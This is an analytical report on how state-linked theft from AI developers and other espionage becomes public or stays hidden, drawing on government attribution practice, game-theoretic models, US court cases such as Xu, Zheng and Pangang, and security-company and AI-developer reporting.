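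The argument for confidential reporting is that companies will report more if reporting does them less harm. A government agency can also do more with the details than the public can. CISA wants better reports so that it can spot connections between incidents that look unrelated to the victims. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Aviation is an encouraging precedent. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The scheme has collected far more reports than anyone would expect pilots to make publicly.

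The analogy with NASA's reports is imperfect, because attackers could read reports of AI theft to learn which of their intrusions went unnoticed, while NASA's reports have no comparable hostile readers. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Customers and investors can't react to a theft they don't know about, and outsiders can't check whether the agency's attribution was sound. A central file on which laboratories have been robbed, and how, would also be an attractive target for hackers, who broke into two of CISA's own systems in early 2024.

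Confidentiality may not be enough to get companies to report. CISA already accepts voluntary reports and can protect them from disclosure. About 80% of Hive's victims didn't go to the FBI, though they could have done so without telling the press. This suggests that companies have reasons besides publicity for staying silent. Some may see no benefit in reporting, or worry about what investigators will find. A legal duty to report probably matters more than a promise of secrecy, which is an argument for finishing the CIRCIA rule.

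The best arrangement is probably a compulsory confidential report within days, followed by publication once the intruder is out and the immediate danger has passed. Investigators would get the evidence while it was fresh, and the public would get a more accurate account than companies can give in the first week. Governments could still withhold cases on security grounds, and they have their own reasons to do so.

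Published totals would help even if individual cases stayed confidential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI developers detect 20 thefts in a year, and would announce 2 of them but report 12 to a government agency in confidence. A published total of 12 would give a much better idea of the scale than 2 named cases, though nobody outside the agency could tell how many of the 12 involved a state. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter, but they will be of little use for this purpose unless CISA reports AI developers separately, because a handful of thefts from laboratories would be impossible to pick out from a total for the whole information technology sector.

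## Why governments name a culprit or stay silent

Governments often know about spying that they don't make public. The Netherlands has handled two Russian operations in opposite ways. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car full of hacking equipment near the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, in The Hague. That October, the government showed the men's passports, photographs of their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to the airport in Moscow at a press conference.

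The public learned of the other operation only when journalists reported it in 2018. According to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence hacked into the network of a Russian group known as Cozy Bear in 2014, and into a security camera that showed who was coming and going. The Dutch warned the Americans about attacks they saw in progress.

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) explains why the OPCW case was easy to publicise. The Dutch had caught the officers in the act, so they lost little or no intelligence by announcing it. If they had learned of the plan through access to Russian computers, a similar press conference would have been much harder, because the Russians could have found that access and closed it.

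The same problem arises with thefts from AI companies. Suppose a US agency is reading a Chinese ministry's email and finds some of a laboratory's unpublished training code. The laboratory has noticed nothing, so the email is the only evidence of the theft. If the agency announces the theft, it will probably lose access to the email. It can instead keep reading to find out who supplied the code, or quietly warn the laboratory, but then the theft won't enter the public record.

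Governments often warn victims privately. *The Washington Post* reported that in 2013 US federal agents told more than 3,000 American companies that hackers had broken into their systems. The indictment of five Chinese military officers in May 2014 named six victims. Some of the 3,000 were victims of ordinary criminals, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the government tells victims much more than it tells the public.

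A victim that has spotted a spy can also feed the spy false data. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a similar tactic against distillation, in which developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the responses less useful to them. This works best if the suspects don't know they have been noticed, so a developer that follows the advice has a reason to keep quiet.

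### Reasons to speak and reasons not to

Egloff and Smeets argue that public attribution is a means to an end, so whether it succeeds depends on what the government wanted from it. Deterrence is an obvious aim, and the Dutch government said in its 2018 cyber strategy that naming attackers would make the Netherlands a less attractive target. The evidence for this is poor. A Columbia University study of nine hacking groups found that exposure did not deter them, although they paused their operations, presumably to replace the exposed tools and servers.

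A better reason to name states is to warn potential victims. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in 2020 that network administrators fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it. Governments can also use a public accusation to bring allies together, prepare for sanctions, or show what behaviour they won't accept. Some motives have little to do with the attacker, since a successful case makes an intelligence agency look good and helps it compete for money.

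Governments worry about escalation as well as losing sources, especially if they have already complained in private and the other side sees a public accusation as a further step. They may also conduct the same kind of espionage themselves. Espionage is illegal in every country, but international law largely doesn't address it in peacetime, and even allies hack each other. Egloff and Smeets therefore think spying cases are a poor starting point for a government that wants to set norms. The United States has tried to get around this by condemning only theft for commercial advantage, which it says it doesn't commit.

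Diplomatic timing can encourage a government to name a culprit or discourage it from doing so. The United States unsealed the 2014 indictment during preparations for a summit with China, which pushed hacking up the agenda. In September 2015, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, US officials were discussing the first sanctions under a new order against foreign hackers (Fortune, 2015). The two countries reached their agreement on commercial hacking that month, and the United States never imposed the sanctions.

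### When blaming pays

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model the decision as a game in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly.

Neither side knows everything. The attacker knows whether it is "vulnerable", meaning that public blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim could retaliate. The victim may be "knowledgeable", meaning that it can convincingly identify the attacker and knows whether blame would hurt. Otherwise it has to guess, and the attacker has to guess how much the victim knows. The best choices are then as follows:

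1. A victim that knows blame would hurt the attacker always blames it.
2. A victim that knows blame wouldn't hurt makes itself look weak by accusing the attacker. It does so only if silence would cost even more, for example because voters are angry.
3. A victim that doesn't know blames the attacker if it thinks the chance that blame would hurt is high enough.
4. An attacker that blame can't hurt always attacks. One that blame can hurt attacks if it would gain more than it would lose, or if the victim is unsure and the attacker thinks it is unlikely to find out enough.

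In the third step, the victim should blame the attacker if it thinks the chance that blame would hurt the attacker is above (C − n)/(g + C). Here g is what the victim gains by blaming an attacker that blame can hurt, C is what it loses by blaming one that blame can't hurt, and n is what it loses by staying silent. If g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 20%, although the victim has learned nothing new about the attacker.

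A victim can therefore know who stole from it and still be right to say nothing. Edwards and colleagues suggest this may explain American restraint over Chinese industrial espionage. The United States considered such theft illegitimate, so it was reluctant to respond in kind, and China had fewer industrial secrets worth stealing. Edwards and colleagues also find that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution, because it doesn't stop an attacker that blame can't hurt.

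The model also implies that a government loses almost nothing by staying silent about a theft only it knows of, because the public can't be angry about something it hasn't heard of. Governments are under the most pressure to name a culprit when a break-in is already public, so they have the least reason to add the cases missing from the record. The model's first step looks too strong. If blaming the attacker would expose an intelligence source worth more than what the government would gain by speaking, it would stay quiet even if blame would hurt.

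Edwards and colleagues concede that policymakers would struggle to put values on any of these costs, which also makes the model hard to test. It fits Syria's initial silence after Israel bombed a nuclear facility there, but it could also have fitted an accusation if the values were chosen to suit. The model is more useful for working out what to ask about a silent government than for predicting what that government will do.

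### Hiding behind the usual suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three errors that a victim with several possible attackers can make: missing an attack, seeing one that didn't happen, and blaming the wrong party. For example, in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for network intrusions that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out.

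In the model, each attacker's behaviour changes how much suspicion falls on the others. Suppose China carries out six in ten thefts from AI laboratories, Russia two and everyone else two, and that the clues in a new case fit all of them equally well. An investigator should put the chance that China did it at 60% and the chance that Russia did at 20%. If China doubles its thefts and nobody else changes, the figures become 75% and 12.5%. Russia now runs less risk of punishment for each theft, so it has a reason to steal more. The same is true of the other potential attackers, so when one becomes more aggressive, the rest do too.

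Attackers can also add to the confusion by impersonating another state. Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to US officials. Baliga and colleagues find that the most aggressive states are the most likely to be impersonated, which in AI espionage would presumably mean China. The public record may therefore contain too many thefts attributed to China and too few attributed to everyone else, even if investigators always choose the most likely suspect.

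In this model, better attribution improves deterrence if it reduces false alarms, but it can weaken deterrence if a defender pursues too much certainty. A government that used to act on good evidence may stop doing so once it gets conclusive proof in some cases, because the remaining cases look weak by comparison. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. Governments that took this advice would not publicly name a culprit for many ambiguous thefts.

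### Four ways to accuse

How a government chooses to make an accusation affects how much evidence it needs and how much it reveals. This table describes US practice.

| Instrument | What the government needs | What the public learns | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical advisory | The agencies' own judgement | Methods, technical traces, sometimes the names of companies | Victims, and how the agencies identified the culprit |
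| Joint statement | Wording that allied governments accept | Which state is accused, in general terms | Nearly all the evidence |
| Sanctions | Reason to believe that the target meets the legal criteria | Names and a short justification | Classified evidence |
| Indictment | Probable cause, in the view of a grand jury | Named people, dates, often messages and methods | Intelligence sources |

An indictment is usually the most informative of the four, and prosecutors must expect a defence lawyer to attack their evidence. That pressure is weaker if the defendants are in China and will probably never stand trial. Sanctions can reach people whom courts cannot, but the standard is lower. The October 2026 sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft did not require a finding that China's government was involved.

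Joint statements carry diplomatic weight, but their wording can depend on the most cautious participant. In July 2021 the United States and its allies issued coordinated statements condemning the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers. The United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, while the European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory. A database compiler could record two different degrees of state involvement for the same hack, depending on which statement they used.

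Secrecy also makes an accusation less convincing, because outsiders often can't tell whether an agency that withholds its evidence has an excellent source or a weak case. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts were sceptical until more evidence came out.

### Whom governments name

Public attribution was extremely rare until the mid-2010s. Egloff (2019), in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia*, wrote that it had become regular within five years. The attributions that Rupp and Paulus collected show that it is now routine for some governments, but only those governments could disclose what share they publicised of the operations they knew about.

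Rupp (2024) notes in *Striking the Right Balance* that states typically accuse their adversaries. When the United States names a culprit, it is nearly always China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Friendly governments spy too. Canada's signals intelligence agency tracked a hacking operation it believed was French, but Canada didn't announce this, and the public found out from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. If a French, Israeli or South Korean service stole from an American AI laboratory, Washington would probably complain in private. The absence of allies from the record of AI espionage is therefore weak evidence that they don't take part.

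China makes accusations too. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, reports a foreign ministry spokesperson's complaint that the United States had never responded. In late 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre accused the United States of hacking two Chinese technology organisations to steal trade secrets. When attackers disrupted DeepSeek's services in January 2025, Chinese state media reported that the attacks came from American internet addresses. An address in either country is weak evidence that its government was responsible.

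Chinese officials also sometimes avoid making accusations. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

The United States and China each dismiss the other's evidence. 凤凰网's *三问美国情报头子* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, lists American accusations from June, August and September 2026 and says that the United States has never produced conclusive proof of any of them. This is a fair criticism of statements that rest on secret evidence, but it ignores the contracts and chats in the i-Soon leak. China's accusations deserve the same scrutiny, but China doesn't let independent researchers or journalists check them freely.

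On September 8, 2026, the day the US agencies published their distillation advisory, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke publicly about American spying on China. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Ellis argued that the competition between the two countries is economic, so information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies can count as intelligence. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this "bandit logic". *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, says more cautiously that Ellis "implied" US agencies were spying on Beijing.

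Ellis's argument, as Global Times paraphrases it, is about what the CIA may collect. It doesn't mean that the CIA would pass Chinese secrets to American companies, a practice Washington has traditionally ruled out. But it weakens one explanation Edwards and colleagues gave for American restraint, since the United States now seems readier to respond in kind.

No American operation against a Chinese AI laboratory appears to be publicly documented, but that proves little about whether one has happened. In 2014, documents leaked by Snowden revealed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and obtained source code. No American official had announced the operation. A record built from US statements would have omitted it, and one that also included Chinese statements might have omitted it too if Huawei hadn't noticed the breach.

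### More accusations or more spying?

Official accusations about AI theft became much more frequent in 2026. American policy towards China also changed several times during this period:

- In August 2025 US agencies and their allies published an advisory on Salt Typhoon, a huge Chinese spying campaign against telecoms companies, and named three Chinese firms that had supported it.
- In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to protect a trade truce, according to The Standard's *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*.
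- In early 2026 the administration shelved a ban on China Telecom's US operations and other security measures before a planned leaders' meeting, as reported in The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.
- On April 23 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models. Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* (2026) notes that this was three weeks before a Trump-Xi summit.
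- On August 26 the US seized the domains of the contractor group QTFY.
- On September 8 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, shortly before more planned talks between the two leaders.

This pattern makes more sense if Washington was willing to accuse Chinese companies and contractors but avoided heavy penalties on the Chinese state and large Chinese firms. Trade talks alone don't explain it, since they apparently led to silence in some months but didn't prevent accusations in others. The claim that the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" fits Washington's approach, because it puts pressure on Beijing without calling it the culprit. The accusations could also have been meant as leverage, like the 2014 indictment.

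Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (December 2025) said the administration had not publicly responded to any of several recent Chinese operations. This overlooks the Salt Typhoon advisory. But the operations it listed included a campaign that Anthropic itself had made public, in which a Chinese state-supported group used its model Claude. A record built only from government statements would not have included that campaign at the time.

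Political interest in AI theft was also growing. A bill against model theft reached the House of Representatives in April 2026, and in July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the April memo to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models. A Chinese university has reasons to prefer that explanation, but it's plausible that Kimi K3 and its predecessors made officials more willing to speak.

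A change in policy can sharply increase the number of public cases even if the amount of spying stays the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that the US government learns of 40 thefts from AI companies every year. If it publicises 5% of them one year and 20% the next, the number of public cases rises from 2 to 8. A trade truce could lead the government to publicise none.

Sorting cases by when the conduct took place, instead of when a government announced it, can help show whether an apparent surge is real. A database that used the date of the September advisory would put all six distillation campaigns in 2026, although according to the advisory most of them began earlier. Distillation seems to have spread from one company to several over about two years, not in a sudden burst in 2026.

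Sorting cases by when the conduct occurred undercounts recent years, however, because many of their cases aren't public yet. According to Lee, QTFY broke into US Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024, almost two years before the domain seizures.

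## What court records show and what they leave out

Readers usually learn more from an indictment than from any other official accusation, but prosecutors still have to prove it. In Linwei Ding's case, a judge threw out half the charges after the trial. Claims about foreign governments in court documents can also vary widely in reliability, depending on who wrote them and whether anyone challenged them.

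| Document | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | An investigator, under oath | Why a judge allowed an arrest | That the suspect is guilty |
| Indictment | Prosecutors, with a grand jury's approval | What the government thinks it can prove | Whether it can prove it |
| Plea agreement | Both sides, after bargaining | Facts that the defendant admits | Anything both sides left out |
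| Trial exhibit | Whoever wrote the message or file | What people wrote at the time | Whether they meant it or acted on it |
| Verdict | A jury | That jurors found every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt | Their reasons, or facts the crime doesn't require |
| Post-trial ruling | A judge | Whether the evidence was sufficient, and why | Facts that nobody raised at trial |
| Sentencing memo | One side's lawyers | What sentence they want, and why | A neutral measure of the harm |

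A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, so the evidence gets its first full test at a contested trial. Most federal defendants plead guilty and never have one. Chenguang Gong, the engineer who took missile-detection files, pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. Prosecutors also said he had repeatedly applied to Chinese talent programmes, but his plea doesn't establish whether a state was involved, because the offence doesn't require it. Neither side in a plea bargain has much reason to argue about a foreign government's role, since the defendant wants a lighter sentence and the prosecution wants a certain conviction.

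Exhibits are often the best evidence in a file because people wrote them before they knew there would be a case. The Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), which concerned the GE Power engineer Xiaoqing Zheng, describes many of them. In one message, Zheng's nephew in China reported that a provincial committee had approved the "50 million direct investment fund" they had applied for. In another, he wrote that the governor was about to visit. Zheng also hid 40 encrypted GE files inside a picture of a sunrise, which he emailed to himself with the subject line "nice view".

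The messages are good evidence that local officials backed Zheng's business, but the judges describe none in which an official asked for GE's files. Among the other documents, a contract with a Beijing university lacked the university's signature, and an agreement with another university was apparently a draft. The jury convicted Zheng on only one of 12 counts.

Loss figures in sentencing papers need particular care. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), an appeals court opinion, describes a dispute over how much Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, had meant to cost GE's aviation business, and none of the figures measures what GE actually lost. Probation officers estimated $65 million to $150 million, based on the cost of developing an engine. The defence said zero. The trial judge settled on about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese rival would take 1% of GE's business for one year.

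Press releases about a case are separate from the court record, and later rulings can make them out of date. In January 2026 the Justice Department said the trial evidence showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by China's government. The judge later found that evidence insufficient.

### Four things that keep facts out

Courts can seal documents, which hides them from the public temporarily or for good. Prosecutors kept Xu's April 2018 indictment secret until he reached the United States that October, so anyone counting cases that summer would have missed him. The judges in his appeal filed their opinion under seal on July 24, 2024, to give both sides two weeks to ask for redactions. Neither side did, and the court released the opinion on August 7.

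Protective orders limit who may see evidence and what they may do with it. In the case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group, the government gave the defence more than a million documents, including the alleged trade secrets. *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Ramsey and Yelovich, 2023) reports that the two sides then had numerous disputes over a protective order. Such orders make sense, since publishing a stolen secret at trial would add to the harm done by the theft. But they stop outsiders from judging how valuable the secret was, or whether a state would have wanted it.

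The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 covers evidence that could expose an intelligence source. It works roughly as follows:

1. The defence tells the court which classified information it expects to reveal.
2. The judge decides, usually in a closed hearing, whether the information is relevant and admissible.
3. The prosecution can offer a summary or an agreed statement of facts instead.
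4. If the judge finds the substitute unfair and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charge, or imposes a lesser penalty on the prosecution.

In 1989 this process ended the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica accused of lying to investigators about the Iran-Contra affair. The Attorney General refused to release classified information that the judge considered necessary for the defence, so the judge dismissed the case. Prosecutors can face the same choice between disclosure and dismissal over other kinds of secrets. In June 2026, a Houston judge ordered prosecutors in a chip-smuggling case to give the defence unpublished White House communications about Nvidia's sales to China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge had indicated refusal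 would warrant dismissal.

Prosecutors who expect this problem can avoid it by leaving out the charge that depends on secret evidence. If an intercepted email is the only evidence of a ministry's role, they can charge the thief with trade secret theft and rely on the company's computer logs. The public file may then not mention the ministry at all.

Finally, many defendants are abroad and never stand trial. The same indictment charged Zheng's nephew, Zhaoxi Zhang, with economic espionage and trade secret theft, but he lives in China and police never arrested him. The public knows about his messages to Zheng mainly because Zheng stood trial in New York. If both men had been in China, the allegations would probably never have been tested in court.

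### The case against Pangang

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. In the 1990s the Chinese government made it a priority to develop the "chloride route", a cleaner and more efficient way to produce the pigment. The American chemical company DuPont had the technology and wouldn't sell or license it to Chinese companies.

Walter Liew, a California businessman, recruited former DuPont employees who knew the process. Prosecutors alleged that between 1998 and 2011 Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million to supply it to Pangang companies, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. They also alleged that Pangang arranged for unidentified hackers to break into DuPont's computers. In 2014 a jury convicted Liew of offences including economic espionage.

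In February 2012 prosecutors added Pangang and three of its subsidiaries to the case. These were the first charges against a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that made economic espionage and trade secret theft federal crimes in the US. The companies faced one count of conspiracy to commit economic espionage and one count of attempting it.

For years, prosecutors couldn't serve the summonses. The companies had no suitable US address, and the trial court ruled that delivery to an American affiliate wasn't enough. The case helped prompt a change in the federal rules, which took effect in December 2016 over the objections of Pangang's lawyers. The companies pleaded not guilty in September 2018.

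The following July they argued for the first time that they were arms of the Chinese state and therefore immune from prosecution. They lost in the trial court in 2019 and on appeal in 2021, tried again with new arguments, and lost a second appeal in April 2025.

The appeal rulings are not evidence about the Chinese government. Collins (2021) wrote in *United States v. Pangang Group* that Chinese officials "decided to task Walter Liew" with obtaining DuPont's technology. But the judges had to assume for the appeal that the indictment was true, and no witness had yet testified against Pangang. The U.S. Department of Justice described the evidence at Liew's own trial more cautiously, saying that Liew had met Chinese officials in the 1990s and learned that the technology was a priority, which is different from being given the task of obtaining it.

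In *United States v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (Collins, 2025), the Pangang companies sought immunity by arguing that the alleged theft used a sovereign technique, espionage, and served a public objective of the Chinese government. They accepted the indictment's description of them as state instrumentalities only for the purposes of their motion, so the argument was not a confession of state spying, though a reader could mistake it for one.

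### An abrupt end

The trial began on July 7, 2026, and was expected to last about a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. On July 13, after three days of trial, the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which prevents it from bringing the same charges again. The department gave no reason, and the judge agreed that day.

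Quinn Emanuel (2026), the firm that defended the Pangang companies, credited its own work for the midtrial dismissal, saying it had "dramatically limited" the government's case before trial and then undermined the prosecution's witnesses on cross-examination. That may be true, but prosecutors usually discover fatal weaknesses earlier. Manuel Medrano, a former federal prosecutor, called the dismissal "unprecedented and anomalous" in Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026).

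The government had also been late to disclose FBI interview notes that it had previously said didn't exist. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026) reports that Ryan, a lawyer at the firm, considered this a significant error but warned against assuming that it caused the dismissal. The substance of such notes usually appears in the FBI's formal reports. The firm's *David Ryan Quoted in Daily Journal on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026) reports that he also pointed to witnesses forgetting things, another common problem in old cases. Some of the conduct was nearly 30 years old.

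A problem with the evidence seems a likelier explanation than a political motive, though nobody outside the government can check. A political motive is possible, since Washington had shelved other measures against China that year to protect a trade truce. But prosecutors took the Chinese technology company Huawei to trial that autumn and won convictions on 10 charges, as International Business Times' *Huawei Found Guilty In Major US Corporate Espionage And Iran Sanctions Case* (2026) reported in November. That would be odd if the aim had been to spare large Chinese companies.

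The record supports the conclusion that Liew stole DuPont's secrets and meant to benefit the Chinese state or a company it controlled. The dismissal doesn't undo his conviction or show that Pangang was innocent. No case against Pangang has tested whether Chinese officials ordered the theft.

### A state company under one law but not another

Prosecutors called the Pangang companies instrumentalities of the Chinese government, yet successfully opposed their claim to a foreign state's immunity. The two positions were consistent because the relevant laws define a state company differently.

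The Economic Espionage Act treats a company as a foreign instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign states from lawsuits in US courts, is much narrower, covering a company only if it is an organ of the state or the state directly owns most of its shares. The US government had submitted evidence that, after a reorganisation in 2010, another steel group owned all of Pangang's parent company, and a Chinese state agency owned all of that group. On that evidence, the state could control Pangang without directly owning any of its shares.

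In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the immunities act doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions, which left only older judge-made law. Under that law, the appeals court asked whether Pangang did work comparable to that of a government department. A British oil company had won immunity in 1952 because it supplied fuel to the navy. Pangang looked like an ordinary steel and metals business, so it failed the test despite its state ownership.

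None of these tests depends on whether a government ordered a theft. Prosecutors named the Pangang companies themselves among the instrumentalities that would benefit, so an intent to benefit a state-owned company can be enough. For a private Chinese AI developer, prosecutors would have to show that the government substantially controlled or sponsored it, or that the thief otherwise meant to benefit the government. An expert witness at Zheng's trial called the line between public and private bodies in China "a very blurred one". That might help prosecutors, but it makes their charges less informative about who ordered a theft.

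### How prosecutors proved the state's role in the Xu case

Xu Yanjun joined China's Ministry of State Security in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He used the name Qu Hui and posed as an official of a science association. He and his colleagues invited foreign engineers to lecture in China. Local experts met Xu before each visit to learn which technology he was after, and afterwards assessed the value of what they had obtained.

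In March 2017, someone claiming to represent a university in Nanjing contacted David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer (not the Xiaoqing Zheng who worked for GE Power), on LinkedIn. Before travelling to give a talk, Zheng copied five restricted training files to his own computer without permission. He gave the talk and received $3,500. The FBI interviewed him that November, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him.

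On the FBI's instructions, Zheng offered to meet again but said work was taking him to Europe instead of China. Xu agreed to meet there. He asked Zheng to bring his work computer and to copy its files onto a portable drive. Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018.

Xu was carrying many blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes. Agents also recovered four phones from the two men, but someone remotely wiped one of the phones shortly after the arrest. The others contained documents and messages about Xu's intelligence work and his attempts to get trade secrets from foreign companies. Agents found a photo of a handwritten note with detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

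In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu on all four counts, and he later received 20 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* calls him the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. An FBI official said that the Chinese government had "tasked Xu". The jury could convict him without finding this, but the evidence of his job and his messages makes it hard to doubt. The operation was state-executed on Healey's scale.

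The phones probably mattered most, because they linked the man using a false name to his work for the ministry. A former CIA counterintelligence chief also testified that Xu's approach to Zheng resembled the way spies recruit sources. That testimony would have been much weaker on its own, since an ordinary academic invitation can begin the same way.

If the FBI had charged David Zheng in 2017 instead of recruiting him, the court file might have described only an engineer who took some training files to a paid university talk. The FBI got proof of state direction by persuading an intelligence officer to leave China with his phones. Officers who stay at home could direct similar thefts and leave far less evidence for a US court.

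Even a detailed court record may not explain how investigators found a suspect. In November 2017, the month when agents interviewed David Zheng, the FBI's Cincinnati office came across Xiaoqing Zheng during what the appeals court called "an unrelated investigation". He had lectured at the same Nanjing university that summer. That investigation may have been the one into Xu, which led to charges in Cincinnati, but the judges didn't identify it.

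### Reading a charge of trade secret theft

A state may have been involved even when prosecutors charge someone only with trade secret theft. This charge is easier to prove than economic espionage, as Ding's case showed, and it still carries up to 10 years in prison per count, compared with 15 for economic espionage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that states direct 10 of every 100 thefts that reach court. Prosecutors charge only trade secret theft in 6 of those 10 cases and in about 86 of the other 90. A reader who sees only that charge should lower the estimated chance of state direction from 10% to about 7%. The change is small because prosecutors often choose this simpler charge whether or not a state directed the theft.

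The change would be even smaller if prosecutors avoided espionage charges to protect intelligence sources. They would have the most reason to do so when their best evidence of a state's role was secret, so some of the cases where the government is surest a state was involved may look like private thefts in court.

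## Security companies and AI developers as sources

If the victim, the government and the courts don't disclose a theft, it can still become public when another company that saw it reports it. Security firms watch their customers' networks, and AI developers can see what people do with their models. Much of what outsiders know about state hacking comes from reports by such companies, which usually have products or services to sell.

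### What private companies can see

A security firm learns about intruders mainly from software on its customers' machines and from incident response, the work of investigating a break-in after a victim calls for help. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the company takes in 7 trillion events a day, which lead to more than 36,000 customer notifications and alerts a year. These figures exclude AI startups that don't buy such software. An engineer who steals files using a valid password may appear to be doing normal work, and an intruder who stays hidden for a year is missing from that year's count. Security firms also rarely see who asked for the stolen data.

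An AI developer instead sees how attackers use its models. For one study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and the company can't see what a hacker does after switching to another company's model.

This view can still reveal attacks that no security firm could see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed to get the model but stole one AI vendor's access keys. Anthropic could follow the attacks because the hackers were using Claude, whether or not the companies had good security.

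### How business shapes the reports

Security firms sell protection services and detailed private reports for subscribers, and publish some of their findings for free. A firm that investigates a theft from an AI laboratory may therefore tell only the victim and its own subscribers. A researcher at one firm told the academics Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay that a public report needs "something unique", such as a previously unknown software flaw. Spies who log in with a stolen password can do just as much damage, but their methods are less likely to meet that standard.

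The firms' home countries matter too. The American firm CrowdStrike names hacking groups after animals, with a different animal for each country. Its 2026 list covers 15 countries, including some that are friendly with the United States, such as South Korea and Colombia, but it omits the United States, Britain, France and Israel, which all have capable hackers. In 2015, the Russian firm Kaspersky published the main research on the Equation Group, which outside experts widely link to the NSA. Reading reports from firms in several countries helps, though most of the large firms are American.

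Companies also give the same hackers different names. CrowdStrike calls one Russian group Cozy Bear, Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard, and Anthropic links it to a group it calls GTG-20006. A database compiler who doesn't know this could record one campaign three times. Merging the names can also be a mistake, because each company uses its own data to decide which break-ins belong together, and the resulting sets may only partly overlap.

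### A test of the bias

For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018 to find out how often they covered attacks on civil society. Activists, journalists, charities and other civil society targets greatly interest some governments but can seldom pay for protection. Security companies wrote 629 of the reports, and independent research centres wrote the other 71.

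Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) mentioned a threat to civil society, and 22 (4%) focused on one. When commercial reports named a state behind an attack on civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. Independent reports named other governments, including those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, in 11 of 17 cases.

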